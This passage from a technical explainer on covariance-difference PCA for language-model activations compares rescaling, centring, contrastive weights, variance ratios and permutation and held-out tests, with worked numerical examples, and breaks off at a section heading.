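The eigenvectors of this matrix are those of Σ_B, in the same order, so the leading variance-change direction is B's first principal component, whatever that component represents. With the four-axis Σ_B = diag(90, 1, 1, 6), the eigenvalues are 18.9, 0.21, 0.21 and 1.26. Axis 1 appears to have changed far more than the others, although all four stretched by the same factor.

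This kind of stretch is most likely when the sets come from different layers or different models, because the length of activations varies considerably with depth and between model families, as Xenos and colleagues note. It would give nearly all the eigenvalues the same sign and make the leading directions close to B's own principal components. Neither result is conclusive, because training could actually increase the variance along B's first component and nowhere else.

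One remedy is to divide each activation by its own length. Many models do nearly this with RMSNorm, which gives every activation about the same length and then reweights the coordinates. In the example in *Activation Projection Explainer*, the final RMSNorm reduced the distance between the two means from 144.7 to 9.1, but a probe could still tell the two kinds of answer apart because their activations pointed in different directions. When Lee and colleagues used unit-length activations as a check, the harmful and harmless prompts still separated, so a difference in length could not have been the whole explanation.

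Dividing each activation by its length discards any information the length carried. The activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so if a model expressed a concept more strongly by making the whole vector longer, that difference in strength would be lost. The division also scales each activation by a different factor. In a massive activation, it shrinks all the ordinary coordinates almost to nothing, so tokens with massive activations should be removed before dividing.

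A gentler remedy is to divide each covariance matrix by its trace, which gives the two sets equal total variance. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek, 2026) does this to compare the covariances of images and captions in models that handle both. Dividing by the trace preserves the shape of each cloud of activations and exactly cancels a uniform stretch, but it also discards any real difference in overall spread. The eigenvalues of the difference between the rescaled matrices always sum to zero, so an increase in variance along one direction must be matched by a decrease along others.

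| Axis | Variance of A minus variance of B | As a percentage of each set's total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −5 | −5.2 |

In the four-axis example, where the totals are 106 and 98, rescaling moves axis 2 ahead of axis 1. It also gives axis 3 a slightly negative value, although the two sets have identical variance along that axis. Rescaling gives the same directions as a contrast weight of 106/98, or about 1.08, so a small change in the weight can reorder the results. If a few massive activations dominate the totals, they also determine the rescaling.

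Taking the ratio of the variances instead of the difference avoids the problem. As Carilli, Jackson and Pachter (2025) point out in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis I*, multiplying either covariance matrix by a constant doesn't change the directions the ratio method finds. But if a researcher wants to know whether training spread the activations out overall, the stretch is part of the answer, so it is better to leave the scale alone and report the two total variances next to the eigenvalues.

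### Where to measure from

The algorithm first subtracts each set's own mean. This step is easy to skip, or to do with the wrong mean, because it makes no difference to a mean-difference vector. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) explains that an offset common to both means cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. The offset doesn't cancel in the scatter, because scatter involves squares.

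The offset is also large, so the whole cloud of activations sits well away from zero. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the activations for each vocabulary item, then took the mean of these averages. In GPT-2, the length of this overall mean grew from 35 in the first layer to 379 in the last. The distance from each item's average to the overall mean was typically only 0.8 times the length of the overall mean in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last.

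In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) shows what this does to a raw average. He averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then decoded each average into its highest-scoring words. All three lists began with the same seven words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After he subtracted the general mean, the fantasy list began with "Elven" and the science fiction list included "interstellar", but the sports list was still rather vague.

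To see how the choice of origin affects covariance-difference PCA, let o be the point from which we measure. Let a be A's mean minus o, and b be B's mean minus o. The deviation of an activation x in A from o splits into two parts:

x − o = (x − A's mean) + a.

Scatter about o is the average of (x − o)(x − o)ᵀ. When we multiply out, the cross terms average to zero, because the deviations from a set's own mean do. That leaves

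scatter_A = Σ_A + aaᵀ and scatter_B = Σ_B + bbᵀ.

Now let m be the midpoint of the two means minus o, so that a = m + δ/2 and b = m − δ/2, where δ is the mean-difference vector. Substituting these gives

scatter_A − scatter_B = ΔΣ + mδᵀ + δmᵀ.

Along a unit vector v, the extra terms add 2(m·v)(δ·v) to the difference in variance. This amount is zero when v is orthogonal to either m or δ.

If we centre each set on its own mean, a and b are both zero and only ΔΣ remains. This is the only choice that isolates the difference in variance for every pair of sets.

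Many programs instead stack the two sets and subtract the pooled mean. If A makes up a share w of the data, then a = (1 − w)δ and b = −wδ, and the extra terms come to

(1 − 2w)δδᵀ.

When the two sets are the same size, w = 0.5 and the δδᵀ terms cancel. If A has a quarter of the data, the result is ΔΣ + 0.5δδᵀ, which favours the mean-difference direction. If A has three quarters, the result is ΔΣ − 0.5δδᵀ, which penalises that direction. Collecting more activations for one set could change which direction ranks first, even if neither covariance matrix changed.

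Measuring both sets from B's mean makes b zero and a equal to δ, which adds the full δδᵀ to the covariance difference. Along the mean-difference direction, this increases the apparent variance difference by the squared distance between the means. Some methods include a term like this on purpose. In Contrastive Covariance Steering, Xenos and colleagues measure every class from the mean of all the class means, so that a class's position counts as well as its spread.

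With raw activations, o is zero and m is the large common mean. The matrix mδᵀ + δmᵀ has two non-zero eigenvalues,

m·δ + |m||δ| and m·δ − |m||δ|,

unless m and δ lie on the same line, in which case it has one. Their eigenvectors point along m/|m| + δ/|δ| and m/|m| − δ/|δ|, halfway between the common mean and the mean-difference vector or its opposite.

The four-axis example, where δ has length 6 and lies along axis 3, shows how much this can matter. Suppose we add a fifth axis along which A and B have equal variance and the midpoint of their means is 50 units from zero.

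| Activations measured from | Extra term | Largest eigenvalue | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each set's own mean | None | 10 | Axis 1 |
| Pooled mean, sets of equal size | 0 | 10 | Axis 1 |
| Pooled mean, A a quarter of the data | 0.5δδᵀ | 18 | Axis 3 |
| Pooled mean, A three quarters of the data | −0.5δδᵀ | 10 | Axis 1 |
| B's mean | δδᵀ | 36 | Axis 3 |
| Zero (raw activations) | mδᵀ + δmᵀ | 300 | Halfway between axes 3 and 5 |

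When A has three quarters of the data, the leading direction is still correct, but axis 3 now has an eigenvalue of −18 and looks like the direction along which B varies most compared with A. Raw activations give eigenvalues of 300 and −300, far larger than any real difference in variance. The leading direction then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the mean-difference vector and the same with the common mean, so it mixes the concept and the common mean equally.

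Removing the first principal component is no substitute for subtracting the mean. The component is the direction in which activations vary most, which can differ greatly from the direction of their mean. In the three models that *Centered Ablation* examined, the cosine similarity between the component and the mean activation on harmless prompts was only 0.11 to 0.22.

Centring should come after any rescaling, because dividing activations by their lengths moves the mean. A quick way to check that the program centres each set on its own mean is to add the same large, arbitrary vector to every rescaled activation in A, and to none in B, just before centring. If the centring is correct, the eigenvalues and directions will stay the same apart from rounding error.

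## Subtracting variances or taking their ratio

In the four-axis example, rescaling the two sets to equal total variance moved axis 2 ahead of axis 1 by changing the contrast weight α, which covariance-difference PCA fixes at 1. Other methods tune α, or divide one variance by the other and need no weight. These methods can rank the same directions quite differently.

### The contrast weight

Contrastive PCA takes the eigenvectors of Σ_A − αΣ_B. In the example, the eigenvectors are the axes for every weight α, and the eigenvalues are 100 − 90α, 4 − α, 1 − α and 1 − 6α.

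| α | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 | Axis 4 | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Axis 1 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −2 | Axis 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 0 | −5 | Axis 1 |
| 2 | −80 | 2 | −1 | −11 | Axis 2 |
| 4 | −260 | 0 | −3 | −23 | Axis 2 |
| 100 | −8,900 | −96 | −99 | −599 | Axis 2 |

At α = 0, B has no influence and the result is ordinary PCA on A. Axis 1 ranks first until 100 − 90α equals 4 − α, at α = 96/89 (about 1.08). For larger α, axis 2 ranks first.

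When α is very large, each eigenvalue is roughly −α times B's variance, so the directions are ranked from B's smallest variance to its largest. Axes 2 and 3 have the same variance in B, and axis 2 comes first because A varies more along it. Abid and colleagues note that if B has no variance along some directions, letting α approach infinity amounts to discarding every other direction and running ordinary PCA on what remains of A. With 100 background activations of 4,096 numbers each, 3,997 dimensions would remain, and B would have no variance along most of them only because the sample is small.

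Negative eigenvalues are also harder to interpret at weights α above 1. At α = 2, axis 1 has the most negative eigenvalue, although A varies more along it than B. De Oliveira and colleagues warn that researchers generally take negative values to mean greater variance in B, which is safe only for weights up to 1.

Abid and colleagues explain the weight α geometrically by plotting each direction as a point, with its variance in A on the horizontal axis and its variance in B on the vertical axis. The most contrastive directions lie on the lower-right edge of the resulting region, where no other direction has both more variance in A and less in B. Abid and colleagues prove that the leading directions for all positive α are exactly the directions on this edge. Each α selects the point where a line of slope 1/α is tangent to the edge.

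In the example, the edge is a straight segment from axis 2, at (4, 1), to axis 1, at (100, 90). Its slope is 89/96. At α = 96/89, the line lies along the whole segment, so every mixture of the two axes scores equally well. At any other weight, the line touches only one end. By the theorem, no weight gives a plainly inferior direction, but this is not a basis for choosing one weight over another.

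### Choosing a weight

Abid and colleagues automate the search over weights but leave the final choice to the researcher. Their program computes the leading subspace, usually two-dimensional, at each of 40 weights spaced logarithmically from 0.1 to 1,000. It measures the similarity of two subspaces as the product of the cosines of the principal angles between them, which is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if some direction in one is perpendicular to all of the other. It then clusters the subspaces by similarity and shows a scatterplot for the most typical member of each cluster. For the leading direction in the four-axis example, 11 of the 40 weights would give axis 1 and 29 would give axis 2, so the researcher would have to choose between two plots.

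Their experiment with handwritten 0s and 1s on grass used 5,000 target images of 784 pixels and 5,000 background images. The two digits formed separate clusters at α = 2. The first contrastive component gave positive weight to pixels where people write a 1 and negative weight to pixels where they write a 0. The first ordinary component mostly weighted the edges of the picture. Photographs of the sky worked about as well as grass for the background.

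Their experiment on mice that had received shock therapy used measurements of 77 proteins, with 270 measurements in the target set and 135 in the background. Some of the mice in the target set had Down syndrome, and the researchers used those labels only to check the result. Ordinary PCA mixed the two groups, contrastive PCA mostly separated them, and none of eight other methods did as well. However, the separation depended on the weight α. *Supporting Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction Results with Contrastive Learning* (Fujiwara, Kwon and Ma, 2019) reproduces plots in which the groups overlap at α = 0 and begin to separate at 1.7, while at 36.7 the mice with Down syndrome split into two subgroups.

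The automatic procedure supplied the weights in both experiments, so the results are better evidence for contrastive PCA with a well-chosen weight than for the unweighted difference.

Fujiwara and colleagues also show that a large weight on background variance can favour features that vary slightly in the target and not at all in the background. They looked for the pixels that distinguish handwritten 1s from other digits, using all the digits as the target and all except the 1s as the background. At α = 1.06, the leading direction depended on pixels in the centre, where people usually draw a 1. At α = 22.85, it depended on a few pixels in the lower left that 1s rarely use. Their program selected 1.06 by searching for the weight that best separates one labelled cluster from the rest while keeping at least half the spread that the cluster has at α = 0. This method therefore needs a labelled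 cluster.

De Oliveira and colleagues object that nothing in the output shows which weight is right. They tested this on photographs of men's faces, with happy and angry expressions in A and neutral expressions of the same men in B. The automatic procedure produced weights of 0.2 and 1.7. At 0.2, the faces formed two clean clusters that reflected skin colour, while at 1.7 they separated by expression, though less cleanly. A researcher without labels could easily have chosen the 0.2 plot, which was the wrong one, because its clusters were cleaner.

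The same test also gives a reason to use α = 1. Skin colour should vary equally in the two sets, because the same men appear in both. Setting α to 0.2 leaves 80% of that shared variance, and setting it to 1.7 subtracts more than was there. Only α = 1 cancels it exactly, at least when there are enough data to estimate both covariance matrices well.

*Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (Tu, Foss and Zhao, 2021) replaces the weight with a limit. It maximises the variance in A among directions whose variance in B is at most 1, and this limit determines α. The method also accepts several backgrounds, each with its own limit and weight. On photographs of facial expressions, it distinguished frightened faces from the others better with six separate backgrounds than with one pooled background. But the paper first scales every feature in every dataset to a variance of 1,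 which removes any difference in variance along the individual coordinates. In the four-axis example, this would turn both covariance matrices into the identity matrix, so no direction would differ in variance between A and B.

### A probability model and its limits

Probabilistic contrastive PCA gives the subtraction a statistical model. Li and colleagues suppose that a few hidden factors generate each data point, that a matrix W converts the factors into observed values, and that noise of equal variance in every direction comes on top. They look for the W and the noise variance that make A's data likely and B's unlikely, by maximising

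p(A) / p(B)^γ.

The best W spans the leading eigenvectors of a weighted difference between the two scatter matrices. Ordinary contrastive PCA is the limit of this model as the noise variance goes to zero. With an explicit model, a researcher can handle missing values, estimate uncertainty and generate new data. Li and colleagues caution that the expression isn't a true likelihood unless γ = 0. Standard likelihood theory therefore doesn't apply, and they derive separate inference procedures.

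If the two sets are the same size, γ equals α. The estimated noise variance is the average of the eigenvalues left over after the leading directions, divided by 1 − α. For it to be positive, α must be below 1 and the leftover eigenvalues must have a positive sum. If we keep one direction in the four-axis example, the leftover eigenvalues sum to 6 − 8α, so α must be below 0.75. Axis 1 has the largest eigenvalue throughout that range. Covariance-difference PCA uses α = 1, where the noise formula divides by zero, so it falls just outside the model.

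### Dividing instead of subtracting

The ratio method looks for the direction v that maximises

vᵀΣ_A v / vᵀΣ_B v.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ_A v = ρΣ_B v,

where ρ is the ratio of A's variance to B's along v. This is a generalised eigenproblem, an eigenvector equation with a second matrix on the right-hand side. Standard software solves it directly. In the example, the ratios for the four axes are 1.11, 4, 1 and 0.17, so axis 2 comes first by a wide margin.

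Solving the equation is equivalent to whitening the activations with B's covariance and then running PCA on A. We multiply every centred activation, from both sets, by Σ_B^(−1/2), which rescales the space so that B has variance 1 in every direction. PCA on the transformed A then finds the directions where A's variance is largest compared with B's. Multiplying each of these directions by Σ_B^(−1/2) again gives the corresponding v in the original space.

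*DPCA* (Wang, Chen and Giannakis, 2017), which proposes the ratio method under the name discriminative PCA, shows that this method and contrastive PCA have the same leading direction when α equals the largest ratio. In the example, the largest ratio is 4, and at α = 4 axis 2 leads contrastive PCA with an eigenvalue of exactly 0. The second directions can still differ, and in the example they are axis 1 for the ratio method and axis 3 for contrastive PCA.

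The ratio method's directions are usually not perpendicular. Suppose Σ_A has rows (8, 2) and (2, 2), and Σ_B has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1).

| Method | Leading direction | Variance in A | Variance in B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | (2, 1) | 8.4 | 3.4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Ratio | (1, 2) | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3 |

Both methods return (1, −2) as their second direction, and the variance along it is 1.6 in each set. This direction is perpendicular to (2, 1) but only 53 degrees from (1, 2).

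In this example, A has the same covariance as B plus extra, independent variation along (2, 1), and the difference recovers that direction exactly. The ratio method returns Σ_B⁻¹ times that direction, which leans away from the first axis because B varies so much there. The ratio direction is better for measuring how much of the extra variation an activation contains. A researcher who wanted to produce the extra variation by adding a vector to the activations would use (2, 1). The two methods give the same direction if the extra variation lies along one of B's principal components.

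Division fails when B has no variance along some direction. In the earlier example with two activations per set, A's were at its mean plus and minus (6, 0) and B's were at its mean plus and minus (5, 2). Along (2, −5), B's variance is zero and A's is about 5, so the ratio is infinite. The difference is largest along (2, −1), where both sets vary. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that Σ_B is invertible, which requires B to have more activations than each activation has dimensions. If Σ_B is not invertible, one can first reduce the number of dimensions, or add a small constant λ to B's variance in every direction, replacing Σ_B with Σ_B + λI.

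Experiments on mouse proteins don't settle which method is better. Wang and colleagues used the ratio to separate treated from untreated mice with Down syndrome. Contrastive PCA also separated them, at weights of about 3.6 and 27.8, but searching for a weight made it take 15 times as long. When Tu and colleagues separated mice with Down syndrome from normal mice, the ratio did better than ordinary PCA but worse than contrastive PCA at every weight they tried.

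### Common spatial patterns

Researchers who study brain signals used the ratio long before contrastive PCA existed. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, which Blankertz, Tomioka and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Spatial Filters for Robust EEG Single-Trial Analysis*, describe as giving a rather blurred image of brain activity. *Temporal and Spatial Features of Single-Trial EEG for Brain-Computer Interface* explains that, once the signal is filtered to the frequencies of interest, higher variance means a stronger rhythm. The common spatial patterns method finds weighted combinations of electrodes whose variance is high when someone imagines moving one hand and low when they imagine moving the other.

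He and Wu (2018), in *Spatial Filtering for Brain Computer Interfaces*, trace the method to a 1990 paper by Koles and colleagues, who compared healthy people with patients. Koles and colleagues whitened the data using Σ_A + Σ_B. After whitening, the two covariance matrices sum to the identity matrix, so they have the same eigenvectors and each pair of eigenvalues sums to 1. The direction with the largest share of variance from A therefore has the smallest share from B, and researchers keep a few directions with the largest shares from A and a few with the smallest. In the four-axis example, the shares for A are 0.53, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.14. Later researchers solved the generalised eigenproblem for Σ_A and Σ_B directly, and He and Wu show that this gives the same directions.

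He and Wu also tested two changes to the method on two datasets of recordings of imagined movement, one from seven people and the other from nine. Requiring the directions within each half of the set to be perpendicular made classification slightly worse. Adding λI to the denominator improved classification even though the variance ratios fell slightly, which suggests that the original directions had partly fitted noise.

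These recordings had 59 and 22 EEG channels, whereas a language model's activation has thousands of dimensions, so regularisation probably matters more for activations. An EEG classifier can also use the variance within each trial, because a trial contains many measurements over time, while a single activation is one measurement and has no such variance.

### Generalised contrastive PCA

De Oliveira and colleagues designed generalised contrastive PCA to remove the contrast weight. The version they recommend for comparing two conditions on equal terms maximises

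vᵀ(Σ_A − Σ_B)v / vᵀ(Σ_A + Σ_B)v.

The score ranges from −1, when only B varies along v, to 1, when only A does. It is 0 when the variances are equal. Swapping the two sets flips the sign of every score. Other versions use A/B or (A − B)/B.

| Axis | A − B | A/B | (A − B)/B | (A − B)/(A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −5 | 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.71 |

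The three relative scores rank directions in the same order. If the ratio is ρ, the others are ρ − 1 and (ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1), which both increase with ρ. All three scores also have the same eigenvectors if both covariance matrices are invertible. The bounded score is twice A's share in common spatial patterns, minus 1, so it gives the same directions as the 1990 method on a scale that is easier to read.

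Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi (2025), in *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition*, make the general point in a reply published in the same journal, PLOS Computational Biology. De Oliveira and colleagues compute the eigenvectors u of M⁻¹(Σ_A − Σ_B)M⁻¹, where M is the matrix square root of Σ_A + Σ_B. Substituting u = Mv and multiplying by M on the left gives

(Σ_A − Σ_B)v = λ(Σ_A + Σ_B)v,

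which is a generalised eigenproblem. Woller and colleagues confirmed that standard solvers give equivalent results. They also dispute the description of the method as unsupervised, since anyone who divides data into two sets has in effect labelled it. Jackson, Carilli and Pachter (2026), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II*, extend the same framework to data with spatial positions and to data made up of curves.

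The equivalence makes the method less novel but doesn't weaken the evidence for it. De Oliveira and colleagues simulated data with 100 dimensions, doubling the size of two low-variance dimensions in A and two others in B. With 100,000 samples, the unweighted difference recovered all four. With 1,000 samples, it favoured high-variance dimensions, where the estimation error was larger than the real changes. A weight of 2 recovered A's two dimensions but not B's, and the bounded score recovered all four. The simulation suits a relative score, though, because the changes were proportional and occurred in low-variance dimensions.

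A test on rat brain recordings had no such built-in advantage. The researchers compared activity after a run along a track with activity beforehand, to look for signs of the brain replaying the run. When they projected activity from the run itself onto the two leading directions of the bounded score, the start, the end and the site of an unpleasant air puff appeared in separate places. Contrastive PCA's automatic procedure did not reveal this structure with 48 components, but with two components, one of its suggested weights, 1.4, did. Its results therefore depend on the number of components as well as the weight.

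The bounded score still requires plenty of data. De Oliveira and colleagues' program drops directions along which neither set varies, which prevents division by zero but doesn't make the remaining scores informative. In the earlier example with 100 activations per set, ΔΣ has 99 positive and 99 negative eigenvalues regardless of where the data came from. The method then returns 99 directions with a score of exactly 1 and 99 with a score of exactly −1.

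The program also offers versions that force the directions to be perpendicular. De Oliveira and colleagues say this constraint usually makes little difference, except when some dimensions have much more variance than others, as they do in many language models. Woller and colleagues consider it a strength that the directions need not be perpendicular, because the constraint makes each later direction depend on the earlier ones. The perpendicular version alternates between taking directions from the top and the bottom of the ranking, and they worry that a noisy direction from the bottom could restrict the search for a real one at the top.

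### When the background has no dataset of its own

All these methods need a set B that contains the unwanted variation. PCA++, which Wu, Sun and Yang (2025), in *PCA++*, introduced, uses pairs of observations instead. The two members of a pair share the signal of interest but have independent backgrounds, as two photographs of one object in different places would. (Tu and colleagues discuss an unrelated method with a similar name, cPCA++, which is the plain variance ratio.)

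PCA++ first computes the cross-covariance between the first and second members of the pairs, and makes it symmetric by averaging it with its transpose. The independent backgrounds cancel on average, leaving the covariance of the shared signal. The method then solves

S⁺v = λSv,

where S⁺ is the symmetric cross-covariance and S is the ordinary covariance of the first members. If the shared signal has variance 3 along some direction and everything else has variance 1, λ is about 3/4. A direction with background variance of 100 and no shared signal has a λ near 0.

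Dividing by S matters because the cancellation is imperfect in a finite sample. Wu and colleagues prove that without this division, a strong enough background can pull the leading direction away from the signal. When there are few observations relative to dimensions, the division becomes unstable, so they keep only the leading principal components of S.

PCA++ finds what stays the same within pairs, whereas covariance-difference PCA finds what varies more across one set than across another. PCA++ is also nearly the reverse of PCA on paired differences, which finds directions along which the members of a pair differ.

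### A rule for choosing

The difference favours directions that already have a large variance. A 10% increase from a variance of 100 gives a larger difference than a quadrupling from 1 to 4. The ratio favours directions with very little variance in B, which may be noise. If the example had a fifth axis with variances of 0.01 in A and 0.001 in B, it would rank first by ratio, at 10, although its difference is only 0.009.

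Subtracting variances is the better default when there are few activations relative to their dimension, or when the aim is to recover the direction of added variation in the model's own units. Taking their ratio is better when B has many more activations than dimensions and proportional change matters more than absolute change, or when one set may be a stretched copy of the other.

A compromise is to add λI to the denominator of the bounded score. At λ = 0 this gives the ratio method's ranking, and as λ grows the ranking approaches that of the plain difference. In the four-axis example, axis 2 leads until λ reaches about 74, and axis 1 leads after that. With any of these methods, it is useful to report each direction's variance in A and in B, because a direction with variances of 100 and 90 needs a different kind of caution from one with variances of 0.01 and 0.001.

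## Telling a real change of variance from noise

The four-axis example uses exact variances. A researcher has only estimates from a finite sample, and two estimates are rarely equal even when the true variances are. Ranking directions by the difference between estimates also tends to put the least reliable estimates first.

### Sampling error along one direction

Take a direction chosen before anyone looks at the data. If the activations have a Gaussian distribution along it with variance σ², an estimate of that variance from n activations has a standard error of about

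σ²√(2/n).

The standard error of a variance estimate is proportional to the variance. For two independent sets of n activations each, the squared standard errors add, so the difference has a standard error of √(2/n) × √(σ_A⁴ + σ_B⁴). With 200 activations per set, √(2/n) is 0.1.

| Axis | Variance of A minus variance of B | Standard error | Difference divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13.5 | 0.7 |
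| 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | −5 | 0.6 | −8.2 |

Axis 1 ranks first, but its difference is less than one standard error from zero. In repeated samples of this size, A would appear to vary less than B along axis 1 about 23% of the time, and axis 2 would show a larger difference than axis 1 about 30% of the time. With about 1,450 activations per set, axis 1's difference would be two standard errors from zero. The evidence for a difference along axes 2 and 4 is already strong.

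The Gaussian formula underestimates the standard error of the variance when the distribution has heavy tails. The general standard error is σ²√((κ − 1)/n), where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute. A kurtosis of 9 would give twice the standard error of a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3.

Matched prompts can make the error much smaller because the same sampling noise then affects both sets. If paired activations had a correlation of 0.99 along axis 1, the standard error of the difference would fall from 13.5 to about 2.1, and 200 pairs would be enough to detect the difference of 10.

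### What noise looks like in thousands of dimensions

Covariance-difference PCA searches the sample for the direction whose variance differs most between the two sets. With thousands of dimensions, it can always find a large difference, even if that difference is only noise.

Suppose that A and B each contain 500 activations of 4,096 numbers, all drawn from one Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction. Along a direction chosen in advance, the difference in sample variance has a standard error of 0.09. But after centring, the activations in A span at most 499 dimensions, so their total variance of about 4,096 averages about 8.2 per dimension within that span. B was drawn independently, so its variance along a typical direction in that span is only about 1. The same holds with A and B swapped, so each set appears to vary far more than the other along hundreds of directions.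 ΔΣ has rank at most 998, so at least 3,098 of its eigenvalues are zero.

Random-matrix theory gives the size of the other eigenvalues. *Almost all quantum channels are equidistant* (2016) derives the limiting distribution for the difference of two such sample covariance matrices as the dimension and the sample sizes grow in proportion. By its formula, for 500 activations of 4,096 numbers, the nonzero eigenvalues all have absolute values between about 3.1 and 14.3. *Spectral statistics for the difference of two Wishart matrices* (Kumar and Charan, 2020) derives the distribution for samples at least as large as the dimension. In its simulations, the distribution fits fairly well with as few as 8 dimensions. The table uses both results.

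| Activations per set, 4,096 dimensions | Range of eigenvalues from noise alone | Standard error along a direction chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −14.3 to 14.3 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | −3.3 to 3.3 | 0.03 |
| 40,960 | −0.92 to 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 409,600 | −0.28 to 0.28 | 0.003 |

Even with ten times as many activations as dimensions, noise alone can make a direction's variance look almost 1 higher in one set than in the other when the true variance is 1 in both.

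Noise is harder to rule out in real activations because they vary much more along some directions than others. *Matrix Concentration Inequalities and Free Probability II* (2024) proves that if one direction has a large enough variance, the error in a sample covariance matrix has an eigenvalue separated from the rest. With 500 activations of 4,096 numbers each, this happens once the direction has about 4.9 times the variance of the others. A high-variance direction can therefore look like a change even when it is identical in both sets. Mariétan and Morgenthaler (2020), in *Statistical applications of random matrix theory*, study such isolated eigenvalues, which they call residual spikes, and warn that they can lead a test to reject equality when the two covariance matrices are equal.

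Noise can also hide real directions. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives a threshold for ordinary PCA. If one direction has variance λ and all the others have variance 1, the leading sample eigenvector contains no information about that direction unless λ exceeds 1 + √(d/n). For 4,096 dimensions and 500 activations, the threshold is about 3.9. A direction with a true variance of 10 would pass it, but its sample eigenvalue would be about 19, and the estimated direction would have a cosine similarity of only 0.69 with the true one. Covariance-difference PCA is unlikely to do better, because subtracting B's covariance adds a second source of error.

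Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2016) write in *Testing High Dimensional Covariance Matrices, with Application to Detecting Schizophrenia Risk Genes* that, in high dimensions, the top eigenvalue of the difference matrix need not be a consistent estimate, and there is almost no hope of recovering the eigenvectors reliably without extra assumptions. They assume that only a few genes are involved in the change, so they search only for directions with few non-zero entries. That assumption is harder to defend for a language model's residual stream, where a concept's direction can lie at any angle to the axes.

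### Shuffle the labels

Covariance-difference PCA falls just outside the probability model of Li and colleagues, but a researcher can still find out how large the eigenvalues would be if the labels A and B meant nothing:

1. Subtract each set's own mean, then pool the activations.
2. Divide the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute ΔΣ for these groups and record its most positive and most negative eigenvalues.
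4. Repeat about 1,000 times, and count how often the shuffled eigenvalue is at least as extreme as the real one.

If fewer than 5% of shuffles give a top eigenvalue as large as the real one, noise is an unlikely explanation for it. Searching for a maximum biases the real and shuffled top eigenvalues upward in the same way, so they need no correction. *Set-based differential covariance testing for high-throughput data* (2017) makes this point about permutation in general.

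Zhu and colleagues used a test of this kind to compare gene activity in brain tissue from 258 people with schizophrenia and 279 without it. For a group of 1,411 genes, 1,000 shuffles gave a p-value of 0.014.

Each set's mean must be subtracted before shuffling, because otherwise each shuffled group would contain two separate clusters. In the four-axis example, the means are 6 units apart on axis 3, so the variance of each shuffled group along that axis would be about 10 instead of 1. The extra variance would increase the sampling noise, which could hide a real change.

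*Permutation test for the multivariate coefficient of variation in factorial designs* (2020) explains that a permutation test is exact if the items being shuffled are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. Tokens from the same prompt resemble each other, so they don't meet this condition. With 20 prompts of 100 tokens each, a set has 2,000 activations, but if the tokens within a prompt were nearly identical, the set would contain only about as much information as 20 activations. The true standard error would then be about ten times what the formula gives for 2,000. Shuffling individual tokens would hide this problem, whereas shuffling whole prompts preserves the resemblance within them. If the same prompts appear in both sets, swapping the labels at random within each pair is better because it keeps the benefit of matching.

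A small p-value does not prove that the covariances differ. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) points out that permutation tests are exact for the hypothesis that two whole distributions are equal, but not necessarily for weaker hypotheses, such as equal means. Equal covariance is also a weaker hypothesis, so if A had heavier tails than B but the same covariance, the test could reject too often. Subtracting estimated means also makes the test slightly inexact.

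A large p-value is weak evidence that nothing changed. Zhu and colleagues simulated a change along one direction in 500 dimensions, with 100 Gaussian samples per set and four covariance structures. Their test detected the change every time under one structure, but 3%, 5% and 12% of the time under the others.

Formal tests are an alternative to shuffling. *A New Two-Sample Test for Covariance Matrices in High Dimensions* (2025) combines a measure of the overall difference with a comparison of the two matrices' leading eigenvalues. *Universal Bootstrap for Spectral Statistics* (2024) develops a resampling method for tests based on a matrix's largest absolute eigenvalue and evaluates it in simulations with up to 2,000 dimensions and 100 or 300 samples. Both test the whole matrix, so neither replaces a check on the particular direction a researcher wants to use.

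### Measure the variances on held-out activations

In the four-axis example with 200 activations per set, shuffling would miss the change on axis 2. The variance there differs by 3, which is seven standard errors from zero. But the shuffled difference along axis 1 has a standard deviation of about 13, so the top shuffled eigenvalue would often exceed 3.

A held-out test avoids this problem. The researcher splits the prompts in half, finds the directions on one half, and measures the variances of A and B along them on the other half. The second half did not influence the choice of directions, so the simple standard error applies again. With 100 held-out activations per set, the difference would be 3 on axis 2, with a standard error of 0.6, and 10 on axis 1, with a standard error of 19.

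The contrast is much greater when no direction's variance really differs between the sets. If we split the 500 pure-noise activations per set into halves of 250, the top eigenvalue on the first half would be about 25. The difference in variance along the same direction in the second half would be zero, give or take 0.13.

All the tokens of a prompt, and both members of a matched pair, should go into the same half. Otherwise, the halves are not independent and the held-out result will look too good. Swapping the halves and repeating the test is useful because a single split can give a good result by chance. Each fit uses only half the data, however, so the test can miss a weak direction. Zhu and colleagues suggest also using held-out data to choose the number of non-zero entries, by taking the number that gives the largest difference on a test sample.

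### Compare subspaces across the halves

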